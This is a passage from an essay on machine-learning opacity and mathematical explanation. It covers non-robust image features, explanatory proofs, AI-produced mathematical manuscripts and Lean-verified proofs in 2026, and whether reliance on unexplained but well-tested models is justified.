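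In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that real image classifiers rely on patterns like this. They call a feature useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, where y is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog and f(x) is the feature's value for the image x. The feature is robust if the average stays above zero even when an opponent slightly changes every image to make the product as low as possible. In the invented example, f(x) is the distance of the pixel total from the halfway point, and the average product is 5,000. An opponent who may change each pixel by one level can lower the average to −5,000, so the feature is useful but not robust.

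To test whether such features carry real information, they took the CIFAR-10 training photographs, which come in ten categories. They picked a new label for each photograph at random and altered its pixels very slightly until an existing classifier gave it that label. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person, since a picture labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They also made a version in which every category got the label of the next one in the list, so all dogs became "frogs". They did the same with a set of ImageNet photographs showing nine kinds of animal.

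| What the new network was trained on | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, nine kinds of animal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next category's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from what people can see in those pictures would call ordinary dogs "frogs" and get nearly everything wrong. The new network must have learned mainly from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also held for unaltered photographs.

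Later work qualified this finding. Gabriel Goh found that some visible features had leaked into the version with random labels and accounted for part of its success, but he found no such leak in the other version. Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled a classifier, but a new network learned nothing useful from them. Some of these patterns are therefore only quirks of one network. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported that the invisible patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. The basic finding still holds, but it is doubtful whether the patterns reveal much about animals, since they could come partly from how people took or processed the photographs.

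This is a problem for both sides of the argument about opacity. Someone could trace the label "cat" to the pixel total in the invented example and confirm that the total predicts cats in new photographs from the same collection. She would know which feature produced the label and have good statistical evidence that it predicts cats, but she wouldn't know why cat pictures are lighter. Medicine has similar cases. In 2018 researchers at Google reported that a network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors can't do by looking.

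### Proofs that show why a theorem is true

Even when a proof has removed nearly all doubt about a theorem, mathematicians often still want to know why the theorem is true.

The philosopher Marc Lange illustrates this with a calculator. The keys 1 to 9 form a square. Press three keys along a row, column or diagonal, then the same three in reverse, and the result is a number like 123321 or 357753. There are sixteen such numbers, and every one is divisible by 37. Sixteen divisions prove this, but they leave it looking like a coincidence. Another proof notes that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d. The whole number then equals

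1221 × (91a + 10d),

and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. Lange thinks that this proof explains the result because it treats all sixteen numbers alike, and what struck us about the result was that they were all alike.

Mark Steiner had proposed a different test in 1978. He thought that an explanatory proof depends on a characterising property of something in the theorem, so that we can replace that thing with another and see how the result changes. A standard proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction passes this test. If the root were a fraction a/b, a² would equal 2b². That is impossible, because a² has an even number of 2s among its prime factors and 2b² has an odd number. If we replace 2 with 4, the proof fails because 4 contributes two 2s, and the result changes because the square root of 4 is a whole number. Steiner's test resembles Woodward's what-if questions, although we cannot intervene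 on a number.

The usual example of a proof that fails to explain is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and a computer ruled these out one by one. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version with every logical step checked by computer. This removed most of the remaining doubt, but readers learned nothing more about why four colours are enough.

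There may be no better reason, and the theorem may hold because a long list of cases happens to work out. Michael Resnik and David Kushner also argued in 1987 that proofs explain only relative to a question, as van Fraassen held for explanations in general. That seems partly right, since someone who asks only about 123321 needs just one division. But for people who ask why all sixteen numbers are divisible by 37, the second proof is better, regardless of their taste.

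### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third.

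OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a wrong sign in one affected the other two, and it revised fourteen more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, Infobae reports, but he expects some of the proofs that weren't checked in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

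After a Lean check succeeds, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem and that the Lean proof matches the written one. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the first of these for these results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team studied OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but anyone who studied the paper to learn why the result holds would have learned a different argument from the one the computer checked.

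Opinions about insight are more mixed. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

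72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reports that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work by removing technical difficulties. But the proof was still awaiting verification, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it. If it is correct, he can build on it as people use a calculator, without being able to say why the result is true.

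### Seventeen million lines

A result from November 2026 is the clearest example so far of an answer that is certain but unexplained. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a prose version. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

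The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the mathematical equivalent of a full trace. A machine has checked every step, but no person could read them all. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks establish the statement without explaining the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

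Few mathematicians doubted that the hypothesis was true. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or new connections between fields. The Lean proof may well contain such ideas, and people have begun trying to extract them. One team has cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Datta (2026) in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. If that is right, more than 99% of the original was unnecessary, though even a short program can be hard to understand. Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that research on how programmers understand unfamiliar code might help, since a Lean proof is a kind of program.

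An attribution graph might show how Claude came up with a step, but whether the step is valid doesn't depend on how Claude found it. Lean can check the step, which is an advantage over the photograph of the mole, where there is no equally quick and reliable way to check the label.

### Relying on answers without an explanation

Most people who accept the Riemann proof will do so because they trust the checkers. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". Lean is a good authority, though, because the part that checks proofs is small and people have rewritten it in several programming languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to recur in the others.

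Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on answers without explanations. Doctors treated pain with aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials showed that these drugs helped, and London thinks we should judge algorithms the same way. He adds that relying on theory has harmed patients. In one well-known case, doctors gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death, until a 1989 trial found that patients who took the drugs died more often.

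Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that London wrongly compares a drug with a decision. A doctor who prescribes lithium can explain her decision even if she can't explain how lithium works. This is true, but her explanation may be simply that lithium worked in trials. Someone who relies on a well-tested network can say much the same about the network, so the reply does little to distinguish the two cases. Buijsman also admits that we may value doctors more for their reliability than for their reasons.

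Maya Krishnan (2020) argued that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as accuracy and fairness, and can often achieve these by other means. For example, an auditor can find out whether a classifier treats two groups differently by comparing its results for each group, without looking inside it.

A track record is evidence only about cases like those in it. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen patients, its error rate for such patients is very probably below 0.3%, but this doesn't show how accurate it will be for patients at another hospital. Sullivan's mole classifier, for example, was trained mainly on photographs of white skin and is unreliable on other skin.

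Using a model can change the conditions that made its predictions accurate. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and one learned that asthma lowers the risk. The records supported this because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, it would have taken away the care that made the prediction true. An audit of the kind Krishnan recommends could have missed the danger, since the predictions for patients with asthma matched what had happened to them. The researchers noticed it because this model consisted of readable rules and they knew something about asthma. They decided against using a more accurate neural network trained on the same records because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

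London is right that a good trial is better evidence than a plausible theory, as long as conditions stay the same as in the trial. When they change, a tested account of what the answers depend on can show which changes are dangerous. If mistakes do little harm and are noticed quickly, it may be enough to keep checking the model's accuracy.

### What would settle the matter

The dispute over opacity needs an experiment that varies both what people know about the model and what they know about the subject of its predictions. Researchers could give a mole classifier to four groups of doctors. One group would get a tested account of the features the classifier uses, another would get biopsy evidence on how a long list of visible features relates to cancer, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. All the doctors would then say which of the classifier's diagnoses at a new hospital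 are likely to be wrong, and why. Sullivan is right if the account of the features adds nothing for doctors who have the biopsy evidence, and her critics are right if the biopsy evidence is of little use to doctors who don't know which features matter to the classifier.

Researchers could use the same classifier to test how well people can predict its accuracy from its track record alone. Before it moves to other hospitals, one team would see only its past results and another would also see the account of its features. Each team would then predict where the classifier's accuracy will fall. To study the invisible patterns, researchers could photograph the same animals with different cameras and check whether the patterns still predict the label. If so, the patterns probably have something to do with the animals.

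Steiner's test suggests asking where the Riemann proof fails when applied to a different function. The Davenport-Heilbronn function resembles Riemann's zeta function in many ways but violates the corresponding hypothesis, so the proof must fail for it at some step. Many mathematicians expect the failure to involve the prime numbers, because Riemann's function is a product with one factor for each prime and the other function isn't. Someone who understands why the hypothesis is true should be able to identify that step and explain how the proof uses the product there.
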